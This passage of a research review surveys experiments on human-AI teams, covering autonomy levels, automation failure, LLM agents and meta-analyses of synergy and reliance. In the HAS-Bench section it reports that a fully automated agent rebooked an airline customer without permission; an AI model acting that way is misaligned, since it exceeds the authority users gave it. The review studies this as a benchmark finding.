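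The errors fit the prediction better. At level 4, the agent got in the person's way at doorways far more often than at any other level. The two players also spent time holding blocks of the same colour, which hardly happened at the lower levels. This was partly a result of the experiment's design, because the agent could choose which block to pick up only at level 4. People lost ten blocks by dropping them in a corridor or delivering them in the wrong order. Five of these losses occurred at level 4 and three at level 1, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

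When asked which team had performed best, 63% of participants chose level 3 and 17% chose level 4. Participants also preferred to play with the level 3 agent again, and this difference was significant. One described it as "automatic, but still have control". Some called the level 3 agent the cleverest, although the level 4 agent could do more.

The experiment tests what happens when a designer adds only autonomy. It can't show how much coordination support would have helped, because participants had none beyond reports of finished tasks. To find out, researchers would have to run level 4 both as it was and with added support, such as a line on the screen naming the block the agent was fetching. If the added support eliminated the duplicated work, the cause was that people couldn't see what the agent was doing. If the duplication continued, the cause might be that they couldn't redirect the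 agent.

The lower levels also supported coordination in a way that nobody had designed, because a person who has just ordered the agent to find a red block knows that it is looking for one. At level 4 the person gives one order at the start and never gets this information again. Moving from level 3 to level 4 therefore took decisions, knowledge and control away from the person at the same time. The experiment is evidence against permanent full autonomy in such a task, but because the level stayed the same throughout each game, it doesn't test whether changing the level during the work would do better.

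### More information at the same level of authority

The US Army Research Laboratory ran experiments that came closer to isolating the effect of information, because they varied what the agent displayed but not its authority. Barnes and colleagues describe the laboratory's RoboLeader, a software agent that supervises several robots and answers to one human operator. In simulated convoy missions, the operator managed an unmanned ground vehicle, an unmanned aircraft and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats around their own vehicle. RoboLeader suggested a new route when something unexpected happened. Brief explanations of its reasoning made operators less likely to follow bad suggestions, but superfluous information made them perform worse. Operators also differed according to their gaming experience, their spatial ability and how well they thought they could control their attention.

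Later studies divided an agent's explanations into three levels. The first level shows what the agent is doing and plans to do, the second adds its reasoning, and the third adds the outcomes it predicts. Mercado and colleagues tested these levels in a simulated defence of a military base. Participants worked through 24 scenarios, eight at each level. In every scenario the agent proposed two plans and recommended plan A. Plan A was the right choice in 63% of the scenarios and plan B in the other 37%, and participants received alerts that supported the right plan.

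When participants had more information, they accepted fewer wrong recommendations and rejected fewer right ones, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. They trusted the agent most when they could see its predictions.

In that experiment, the predictions were shown with their uncertainty. Stowers and colleagues separated the two and found that showing the uncertainty improved people's decisions, especially by helping them reject wrong recommendations, but did not significantly raise their trust. In simulations of a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad, predictions improved both trust and awareness, while adding information about uncertainty did not help further. Barnes and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find out where and in what form displaying uncertainty helps.

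These studies are good evidence that people judge an agent's proposals better when they can see the reasons for them. They don't settle the question that Blocks World for Teams left open, because their operator approves or rejects a plan, while the two players in that game both move around and can get in each other's way.

### An agent that changes its own level

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) reports an experiment in which one version of the agent changed its level of autonomy during the work. In a computer game, a person and a robot shared an office, separated by a counter, and processed boxes of documents, books and trash. Only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could pick up labels, so neither could complete a folder alone. Each finished folder or shelved book earned five points, and each piece of trash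 earned one. Either could answer the doorbell, and the team missed a delivery if neither did so in time.

Fifty people took part, ten in each of five conditions, and each played three eight-minute rounds. The agent's autonomy was fixed in four conditions, and in the fifth it varied according to rules that depended on the situation. If the robot was confident about which label the person needed, it brought that label. If it was less sure, it suggested one, and if it was very unsure, it asked.

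| Condition | What the agent did when its task ran into a problem | Mean score | Rated intelligence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Stood idle | 206.0 | 2.1 |
| Low | Asked what to do | 197.4 | 2.1 |
| Moderate | Suggested an action and waited | 203.3 | 2.6 |
| High | Acted and informed the person | 210.9 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive | Varied with the situation | 220.0 | 3.6 |

Teams with the adaptive agent had the highest average score, but no two conditions differed significantly. These teams averaged 14 points more than teams whose agent had no autonomy, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. An experiment would need around 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that size. According to the paper's summary, performance was best with the adaptive agent. This is true of the averages in this sample, but the experiment doesn't establish that it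 holds for other people.

The comparison also favoured the adaptive agent because the researchers had written its rules after a pilot study. In that study, 36 people played a similar version of the game at the fixed levels, so the researchers already knew what tended to annoy players. A designer in a new workplace would have to do similar preparation to get similar results.

Teams accepted significantly more deliveries with the high-autonomy and adaptive agents than with the other three. This benefit is unsurprising, since those two agents could answer the door without asking.

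The message logs help explain why an agent that asked questions did no better than one that did nothing. The low-autonomy agent sent 2,181 questions in 30 rounds, about one every seven seconds, and people responded to 27% of them. The moderate agent made a suggestion about every 13 seconds, and people accepted two thirds. The adaptive agent made about half as many suggestions. Horvitz's calculation of how disruptive an interruption would be would have ruled out most of these messages, but the fixed agents did not use it. The interface made the interruptions worse, because players steered with the keyboard and had to reach for the mouse to reply.

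In their comments, players of the less autonomous versions wanted the robot to sort books and answer the door without being told. But they disliked suggestions to change what they were doing. The high-autonomy agent made only suggestions of that kind, and people answered 15% of them. One player complained that the robot had asked for help with the door when the player was already on the way there.

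The ratings favoured the adaptive agent less consistently than the intelligence scores suggest. The only significant difference in those scores was between the adaptive agent and the one with no autonomy. Players rated the moderate agent slightly higher than the adaptive one for helpfulness and clearly higher for capability (4.5 against 3.9). The researchers had also programmed the robot to misjudge some label colours, but players usually found a use for the wrong label or ordered another, so these errors did the team very little harm. Adaptation might matter more in a job where mistakes have serious consequences, and the researchers suggest testing it there.

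### When the automation fails

The agent in Blocks World for Teams never failed, and the office robot's mistakes were easy to correct. Human-factors researchers have spent decades studying the harder case, in which a person has to take over from automation that suddenly stops working or misses something.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is the degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a pattern that several of them had found in the 2014 pooled analysis at issue in the dispute over levels of automation. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while everything works, but it makes people less aware of what the system is doing and worsens performance when the automation fails. They named this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. In the pooled analysis, the degree of automation had an average rank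 correlation of 0.51 with routine performance, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 with performance after a failure, across only nine. The trade-off was sharpest where automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people doing a simulated control task benefited most when a computer carried out the actions, but they then recovered less well from a failure. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people did a simulated air traffic control task with software that sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. They resolved the missed conflicts faster when they had been working with the less automated version of the software.

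*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* also reports that performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either generated them alone. This suggests that sharing a decision is not always a safe compromise.

A designer can sometimes keep the person involved in one important step and automate the rest. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance (2014)* compared manual, partly automated and fully automated versions of a pilot's task in simulation. In the partly automated version, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Tracking errors were highest under manual control, and pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. These results support leaving the release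 decision to the pilot for performance reasons, in addition to the ethical reasons people usually give.

The main dispute is whether the lumberjack effect also occurs among experts in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this with experienced operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. A computerised system helped the operators through test procedures at four degrees of automation, one of them manual. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation coped no worse, and one measure of their awareness improved.

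Wickens and colleagues object that the valve failed but the computerised system kept working. This is a serious objection, because operators did not have to take back any task they had handed to the system. They also point out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that the awareness test asked which readings were important without checking whether operators knew the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The operators' ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch with more automation.

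The nuclear experiment therefore doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, but the reply provides no new evidence that the effect holds for experts. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning think complex systems behave too unpredictably for anyone to deduce performance in them from laboratory findings. They would rather develop design principles by observing the systems themselves.

### Does a middle level work best?

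High automation can leave people unprepared for failure and low automation can leave them overworked, so a moderate level may work best. Some experiments do find that performance peaks at a moderate level. *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction* describes an experiment in which one person controlled several robots at three levels of automation. A moderate level improved performance and higher levels made people disengage from the task, but the best level also depended on the operator.

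Other experiments found no such peak. With robots that people controlled through brain signals, *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* found the lowest workload and the best usability ratings under full automation. Shared control was no less tiring than the most manual version, perhaps because steering by brain signals is exhausting. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people identified fewer targets correctly under manual control than when software acted with their consent or acted unless they vetoed it. For evaluating websites, *The fine line between automation and augmentation in website usability evaluation* found an average of 1.5 correct classifications with full automation, and about 2.3 in both a middle version and one that left more to the person. Involving a person improved the results, but giving that person a larger role did not improve them further.

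The peak therefore depends on the task and on whether the experiment includes failures. If the automation always works, the experiment measures its benefits but leaves out most of its drawbacks.

Adaptive automation tries to avoid a permanent compromise by changing the level of automation when needed, usually because the operator is overloaded. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system for the opposite problem, in which a controller has too little to do and stops paying attention. While the controller is alert, the software resolves predicted conflicts itself. When vigilance drops, it only highlights the aircraft at risk and leaves the controller to act. It also uses an eye tracker to highlight any aircraft the controller hasn't looked at for a while.

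This reverses the assumption that a struggling person needs more help. Its safety depends on how quickly manual work restores attention, because the controller gets the harder job when they are least ready for it. A sensor that misread concentration as boredom could also add work during a busy period.

### Who hands over the decision

The same division of work can affect people differently depending on who proposed it. According to *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), earlier research on information systems found that people felt more in control and more satisfied when they delegated a task themselves, but could resist when the system initiated the delegation. The participants in the office game reacted similarly when the robot proposed a better use of their time.

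Partial automation can increase people's sense of control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, participants performed a continuous movement task with varying amounts of automated help. They felt more in control with a third of the movement automated than with none. The feeling levelled off with more help and dropped suddenly under full automation, even though they rated performance highest at that level. The help probably made the result match their intentions more closely until they had nothing left to contribute.

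A language-model agent can produce a similar effect by returning control at the right moments. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compared three types of agent: one with no autonomy, one with full autonomy, and one that returned the decision to the user only when it detected a possible privacy risk. Users reported more control with the third type than with the first, although they directly oversaw fewer of its actions. The researchers recognise that users can feel in control without catching the agent's errors. If the agent fails to detect a risk, the user never gets the decision and has no reason to feel uneasy.

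In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), an agent and a person each have a figure in a maze, and the team tries to reach a target in as few turns as possible. Before each turn, the agent chooses whether to move its own figure or delegate the move to the person. The researchers varied the starting positions so that sometimes the person had the shorter route, sometimes the agent did, and sometimes neither had an advantage.

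They tested four language models. The models that could reliably solve the maze alone almost never involved the person without a reason, but handed over about 80% of first decisions when the person had the shorter route. A weaker model, Command R, didn't distinguish between the situations. The stronger models were mostly dividing the work correctly, though they might have looked like poor collaborators if judged only by how often they involved the person. However, the task is unusually easy to judge because both routes are on the map and the agent doesn't need to guess whether the person knows something it doesn't.

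### Language-model agents with and without a partner

In most office tasks, the main reason to involve a person is what they know. Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Collaborative Gym* with three tasks: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing a table of data. A fully autonomous agent worked from the initial request. A collaborative agent could also message its partner, wait for replies and see its partner's changes in a shared workspace. The agent and its partner did not have to take turns.

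In one set of trials, another language model played the user and had task information that the agent lacked. The table gives the results for agents running on GPT-4o. Quality was measured from 0 to 1, and only for work that the agent delivered.

| Task | Delivered by the autonomous agent | Delivered with a simulated user | Quality, autonomous | Quality, with a simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
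| Travel plan | 87.3% | 74.5% | 0.591 | 0.641 |
| Related work | 96.0% | 98.0% | 0.583 | 0.588 |
| Data analysis | 99.1% | 92.7% | 0.408 | 0.311 |

Collaboration improved the finished travel plans, but the collaborative agent ran out of steps more often. If an undelivered plan counts as zero, the autonomous agent averages 0.52 and the collaborative agent 0.48. In data analysis, collaboration reduced both the delivery rate and the quality, because the simulated user's input didn't make up for the burden of coordination.

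Real users were much more favourable, preferring the results of the best collaborative agents to those of autonomous ones in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work. The benefit is plausible because travellers have wishes that their requests leave out, and it was largest where personal taste matters most. But Shao and colleagues still found communication failures in 65% of the cases with real users and failures to keep track of the situation in 40%. All the models date from 2024, so those rates are a poor guide to current agents.

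Collaborative Gym compares two kinds of agent, whereas Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-Bench*, vary how involved the person is. Their five levels range from full automation through equal partnership to work that the person leads with an agent on call. They tested five language models on tasks in six areas, including customer service, programming and bargaining. In one task, an airline customer wants the cheapest flights for the day after the original booking. The fully automated agent never asked about the cabin, kept the customer in business class and changed the booking without permission. As an equal partner, the agent asked about the cabin and got authorisation before booking economy. When the person led, the result was just as good but took 50% more turns.

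Equal partnership rescued up to 65.4% of the tasks that failed under full automation and raised scores by up to 36.7 points. Giving the person still more authority brought smaller gains and sometimes made the results worse. Both figures are from the most favourable cases, and tasks such as the airline booking are designed so that the agent lacks something the person can supply. The results show that asking helps in such cases, but a benchmark can't measure how often they occur in ordinary work.

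*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) changed only who selected the data used to train small language models in five subjects, including mathematics, medicine and finance. Normally an agent both searched for the data and selected what to use. In the comparison, the agent still searched, but a person chose which entries to include, under the same budget. Averaged over the subjects, the person's selection matched or beat that of the strongest autonomous agent for all three models trained. The strongest agent is a more demanding standard than an average one, and the result supports having a person make the selection. But the researchers did not measure how well a person would do without the agent's search, so the result can't establish synergy.

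### Short sessions and familiar kinds of team

Most of these experiments are brief, so they may exaggerate the problems caused by an unfamiliar agent and understate those caused by one that people have come to rely on. The players in Blocks World for Teams played one game with the most autonomous agent. With practice, they might have learned that it always searched the nearest unexplored room, and its opacity would have mattered less. A half-hour session also leaves little time for the complacency that Endsley describes to develop.

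A fixed script also lets researchers know exactly what they have varied, but it makes the results harder to generalise because the agent can't answer a question that nobody foresaw. The Blocks World agent was opaque partly because players couldn't ask it what it was carrying. They could ask a language-model agent, which would make opacity easier to overcome, provided that they thought to ask and the answer was accurate.

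Researchers have also studied a narrow range of teams. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 54 experimental studies published before April 2025 that used the term "human-AI team". Most paired one person with one AI. Games were the most common application, and none of the tasks involved negotiation between parties with opposing aims. People managed others in 20 studies, and the AI did so in two.

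The largest group, with 18 studies, consists of what Hughes and Habli call AI assistants, where the AI makes a recommendation and the person makes the final decision. Because these roles are fixed, the studies can show whether advice helps but provide hardly any evidence about flexible autonomy. A smaller group of six studies is closer to Blocks World for Teams, with a person and an AI who depend on each other and interact repeatedly. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings from one type of team apply to another.

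The studies varied the number of people or the number of AIs, but none had several of both. None therefore tested a situation like the disaster response that Jennings and colleagues imagined, which involves many people and drones.

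## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Researchers have to measure how well a person and an AI each do alone before they can tell whether the two should work together. Hundreds of experiments compare people working with AI to people working alone, and a smaller number also test the AI alone. On average, people do better with an AI's help than without it, but the two together do worse than the better of them alone.

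### A review that software keeps up to date

The largest collection of these experiments is AutoAnalysis, which Vaccaro and colleagues released in its current form on 26 October 2026. It is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many experiments. Researchers usually find the papers, read them and copy out the numbers themselves, which takes so long that they rarely update a meta-analysis after publishing it. In AutoAnalysis, agents built on language models do this work and repeat it on a schedule.

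Vaccaro and colleagues registered their rules for selecting experiments before running the software. Each experiment must have people and a generative AI system perform a task together, and must measure how well people do with and without the AI. The paper must be in English and peer-reviewed. In June 2026, the researchers assembled 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. The software then checks the papers that each accepted paper cites and the papers that cite it, and repeats this for every new paper it accepts.

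By late October, this process had found 15,495 records. The software kept 2,403 after screening titles and abstracts, and 420 after reviewing the full papers. It extracted the average scores, their spread and the number of participants from each of the 420 papers. One experiment can test several kinds of help or measure both speed and accuracy, so these papers supplied 1,955 separate effects.

The agents that did this work run on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. To look for mistakes, the researchers had Claude Fable 5.1, a model from another company, repeat the work on 30 randomly chosen papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. Samples this small can miss errors. If 10% of all the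 papers contained an extraction error, about 4% of random samples of 30 would include none of those papers. Two models may also misread a paper in the same way.

### What the two averages mean

Each effect is expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.53 means a difference of 5.3 points.

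Across all 1,955 effects, people with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). This difference is called augmentation. Synergy, which compares the person and the AI together with whichever of them did better alone, averaged −0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the two together would score 3.5 points lower than the better of them alone.

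The synergy figure comes from 171 effects in only 54 experiments. Those experiments may differ from the rest in their tasks or participants, so adding the two averages together is not a reliable way to estimate how far AI outperforms people.

The synergy test is also slightly biased against the pair. If the person and the AI are equally good, the higher of their two measured scores is usually too high by chance, and the pair has to beat it. With 25 people in each group, the bias would be about 0.1 standard deviations, and it disappears when either the person or the AI is clearly better. It could therefore explain only part of the average loss.

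When Vaccaro and colleagues excluded 8 of the 54 synergy experiments as outliers, the average loss shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 but remained statistically significant. Excluding outliers lowered the average augmentation from 0.53 to 0.45. Smaller experiments tended to report more augmentation, which can happen when researchers publish their successes but not their failures. One standard method for estimating the number of missing results gave an estimate of zero, but the true average may still be somewhat below 0.53.

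The results behind both averages also vary widely between experiments. Chance variation among participants accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the synergy effects. The rest comes from differences in the tasks, the people, the AI systems and the ways of working, so the average is little help in predicting the result for any particular job.

### What has changed since the 2024 analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues had already asked the same questions in their 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers, and hardly any appear in the newer collection.

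| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effects behind it | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effects behind it | 370 | 171 |

The 2026 analysis therefore shows the same main pattern with different experiments and a different kind of AI. The loss is larger, but chance could easily produce a gap of this size between the two estimates. The new average casts doubt on an encouraging trend in the older data, where average synergy rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023.

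The 2024 analysis also found large differences between groups of experiments.

| Experiments in the 2024 analysis | Effects | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

AI helped people most in experiments where the AI alone did better than the person alone, but in those experiments the pair did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust an AI's advice. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

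Much of the same pattern could appear even if everyone used advice equally well. Suppose that advice always raises a person's score by 5 points. A person who scores 80 alone and works with an AI that scores 70 will reach 85, which beats both. A person who scores 70 and works with an AI that scores 80 will reach 75, which is worse than the AI alone. The split in the 2024 results is useful to anyone deciding whether to pair a person with an AI, but it doesn't prove that stronger performers are better judges of advice.

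Decision tasks ask people to choose among options or give a number, whereas creation tasks call for an open-ended product such as a summary. The difference in synergy between the two was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks wasn't, since its confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. Part of the difference may come from whether the person or the AI performed better alone. People working with AI beat the AI alone by 1.07 standard deviations in creation tasks, compared with 0.22 in decision tasks, which suggests that the AI systems of the time were weak at creation tasks.

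In their 2026 analysis, by contrast, Vaccaro and colleagues found that generative AI performed about as well as people in creation tasks and clearly better in decision tasks. As in 2024, people gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were (p = 0.007). But this time the researchers don't identify relative strength or type of task as a predictor of synergy. The older finding that creation tasks suit teams of people and AI may not hold for an AI that can write the whole document itself.

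Despite the average loss, a person and an AI together did better than either did alone in 140 of the 315 comparisons in the 2024 analysis that measured accuracy on decision tasks.

### When the two divide the work

In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues reported that synergy was higher when the person and the AI divided some of the labour, for example by handling different subtasks (p = 0.031). Pairs that did so also showed more augmentation (p = 0.005). This is the pooled result closest to flexible autonomy. In most decision experiments, the person and the AI each make the whole decision, and somebody then has to choose between their answers. Dividing the work can prevent mistakes in that choice by removing the need for it.

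"Division of labour" covers quite different arrangements, as the only three experiments of this kind in the 2024 analysis illustrate:

- Physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of a patient and gave it feedback on particular features, and the AI then made the assessment. This was accurate 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.
- An AI classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person and passed on the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
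- An AI wrote summaries of online posts and people edited them. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 that people achieved by writing their own.

The researchers had fixed the procedure in advance in all three experiments. Average synergy was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true average could easily be negative.

The 2026 result rests on more experiments, but it still can't show that dividing the work causes synergy, because nobody chose at random which experiments would divide it. A researcher who divides a task has probably chosen one that divides well, and may have chosen partners with different strengths. Either choice could produce synergy by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each characteristic separately, so they can't distinguish the effect of dividing the work from the effects of whatever tends to accompany it.

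Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many characteristics without adjusting for the number of tests. If ten characteristics made no difference and the tests were independent, at least one would still have a 40% chance of reaching p < 0.05. A common correction lowers the threshold to 0.025 for just two tests, and a p-value of 0.031 doesn't meet it. They call these comparisons exploratory and ask for controlled experiments. Researchers could give everyone the same task and the same AI, then randomly assign people either to divide the work with the AI or to decide everything jointly.

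Even a causal result would not show whether the division should change during the work, because the analysis records only whether a division existed. Berger and colleagues reread all the studies in the 2024 analysis and found hardly any in which the AI's role could change. In 350 of the 370 effects, the person saw the AI's output either while deciding or after making a first decision. In 8, the person could request help; in 4, the AI judged when to offer advice; and in 2, the AI acted unless the person vetoed it. These averages therefore mostly describe cases in which the AI advises and a person decides.

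An online fact-checking experiment gives more direct support for dividing the work case by case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how people responded to AI predictions and used the results to work out the best policy. Under this policy, the AI decides alone when it is confident, and people decide the uncertain cases after seeing its prediction. Almost all of the benefit came from dividing the cases, and showing people the prediction added a negligible amount.

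The researchers then tested policies on new data, and their method predicted the results accurately. Their plan for this second round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants, each judging eight claims under every way of presenting information. That makes the finding much stronger than a correlation between studies, although it comes from one task and a 2024 AI.

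### Can people learn when to trust the AI?

Berger and colleagues argue that the 2024 average understates what people and AI can achieve together, because the experiments gave people so little chance to learn. A typical study had a single session of 30 cases, without practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, telling participants the right answer after they had decided. In their August 2026 revision, they compare synergy with and without outcome feedback.

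| Experiments | Effects | Synergy (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

If the statistical model is right, the credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true average. For feedback in general, the difference was 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69, a result the researchers call tentative. The evidence was stronger among experiments in which the AI explained its answers. In those, feedback was associated with a difference of 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94 and a 97% probability that the difference was positive. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

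Explanations plausibly need feedback to be useful. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer look as convincing as a right one, and people can learn which explanations to trust only if they later find out the right answers. But the positive estimate for explanations with feedback is uncertain enough that the true effect could be a loss. The clearest result in the table is the negative estimate for explanations without feedback.

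The 24 effects for explanations with feedback also come from only four studies. No study varied feedback experimentally, so the difference might come from the tasks, since feedback requires a task where the experimenter can reveal the answer immediately. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, each time adding one of the other characteristics from the 2024 analysis, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. Any one of those characteristics alone probably doesn't explain the difference, but a combination of them might, or something that nobody recorded.

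They also looked at three studies that had published their data case by case. Participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. An average over the whole session hides this learning, and only three of the ten studies with feedback reported how people's use of the AI changed. Learning may be harder at work, where feedback can be late or unreliable. A doctor may not find out for months whether an unusual spot on a scan was a tumour, and by then may have forgotten what the AI advised.

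### Were the mistakes really mistakes?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make another criticism in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers can't call a participant's decision flawed unless a perfectly rational person with the same information could have found the best decision.

Suppose participants have to predict whether a flight will be late, and know only that the AI is right 80% of the time for both late and punctual flights. If half of all flights are late, a warning from the AI means an 80% chance of delay. If only 10% are late, the same warning means a 31% chance, because most warnings then come from punctual flights. A participant who doesn't know how often flights are late can't tell whether to follow the warning. A researcher who counted every ignored warning as a failure of trust would be judging participants by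 information they didn't have.

This problem was common in the research Hullman and colleagues examined. Their criterion applied to 39 of 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to find the best decision in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. In 25 of the studies, the rule for paying participants differed from the rule for scoring their answers, so people may have been pursuing a different goal from the one the researchers measured.

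The criticism mostly doesn't affect the averages for augmentation and synergy. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can still measure how an AI changes accuracy by randomly assigning people to work with or without it. But the criticism does undermine the common explanation that people performed poorly because they were biased for or against the AI. To test that explanation, researchers need to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, as Guo and colleagues do when they separate the two kinds of loss.

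### Where the fake-review pairs lost points

In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, people scored 69% with help from an AI that scored 73%, which shows that a pair can do worse than its better member. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 25 participants for each condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had each person judge 30 reviews. The researchers simulated the AI by scripting its answers so that they could control how often it was wrong.

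| Type of review | Number shown | AI's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 19 |
| Under 50 words | 5 | 2 |
| More than three exclamation marks | 5 | 1 |

People who saw only the AI's answers did not do significantly better than people working alone. On the ten short or excitable reviews, the group that reached 69% also saw the AI's accuracy for that type of review.

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who knew that the AI was right 20% of the time could have given the opposite answer and been right 80% of the time. Without reading any reviews, a participant who followed the AI on the ordinary ones and contradicted it on the other ten would have given 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 correct answers, or 87%.

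The warnings did not significantly change people's accuracy on the ten difficult reviews that carried them. If people got 55% of these right, the same as the overall score of those who worked alone, they must have got about 76% of the ordinary reviews right to reach 69% overall. The AI got 95% of the ordinary reviews right. By this estimate, the average participant got two or three more of the difficult reviews right than the AI did, but nearly four fewer of the ordinary ones. Most of the lost accuracy came from under-reliance, which means rejecting the AI's answer when it was right.

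The experiment also has the kind of flaw that Hullman and colleagues describe. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the reviews they saw. Cabrera and colleagues reply that the discrepancy affected every group that saw the AI, so comparisons between those groups are fair. The discrepancy probably doesn't explain the under-reliance, since exaggerating the AI's accuracy should have encouraged people to follow it. But participants who noticed the discrepancy may have stopped believing what the researchers told them.

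People who saw the warnings also improved during the session, by about 0.6 percentage points per review. A straight line fitted to their results rises from about 60% at the start to 78% at the end, passing the AI's 73% after roughly 22 reviews. This was an exploratory finding from a small group, so the crossing point is very uncertain, but it supports Berger and colleagues' complaint that a session's average can hide learning. The study wasn't one of the ten that gave outcome feedback, so the participants apparently learned something from the warnings and the AI's behaviour alone.

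In Cabrera and colleagues' bird experiment, which used the same script of right and wrong answers, people made the opposite mistake and relied on the AI too much. On two kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused, people who saw its answers did worse than people who worked alone. They accepted wrong answers on birds that other participants could identify unaided. Their accuracy recovered when the screen also warned them about the confusion, because they could tell the birds apart once they looked carefully. In the review task, by contrast, a person who learned that the AI was unreliable had no better way of spotting a fake.

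The researchers ran a third version with satellite images. People working alone were correct about 90% of the time, far more often than the AI, but people working with the AI did not do significantly better than people alone. So a stronger person doesn't guarantee synergy, contrary to what the 2024 averages might suggest. These participants could correct the AI's mistakes without being warned, and the AI could add little to their accuracy.

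### How experts weigh an AI's advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested professional radiologists, who might be expected to study an AI more carefully than online workers paid two dollars to judge hotel reviews. The experiment varied the information the radiologists received when they examined chest X-rays. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), 227 radiologists took part. Seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but seeing contextual information that the AI didn't have did.

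Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to two errors by the radiologists, who gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings.

Giving an AI's evidence too little weight can change a diagnosis. Suppose half of the patients have a disease, and for one patient the radiologist's estimate of the chance of disease is 30% and the AI's is 80%. If the two estimates rest on independent evidence, the combined chance is 63%. A radiologist who gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight arrives at 46% and may report that the patient is healthy.

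If the AI has already taken into account everything the radiologist noticed, its 80% is the best estimate, and even 63% is too low. Correlation neglect therefore makes people defer too little to the AI when they disagree with it and be too confident when they agree.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these errors, hospitals should send each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. This policy is close to the one from the fact-checking experiment. Their argument for dividing work is stronger than the one from the exploratory result in AutoAnalysis, because it includes a tested explanation of why joint decisions fail. But an AI that decides a case alone can't use the contextual information that helped the radiologists.

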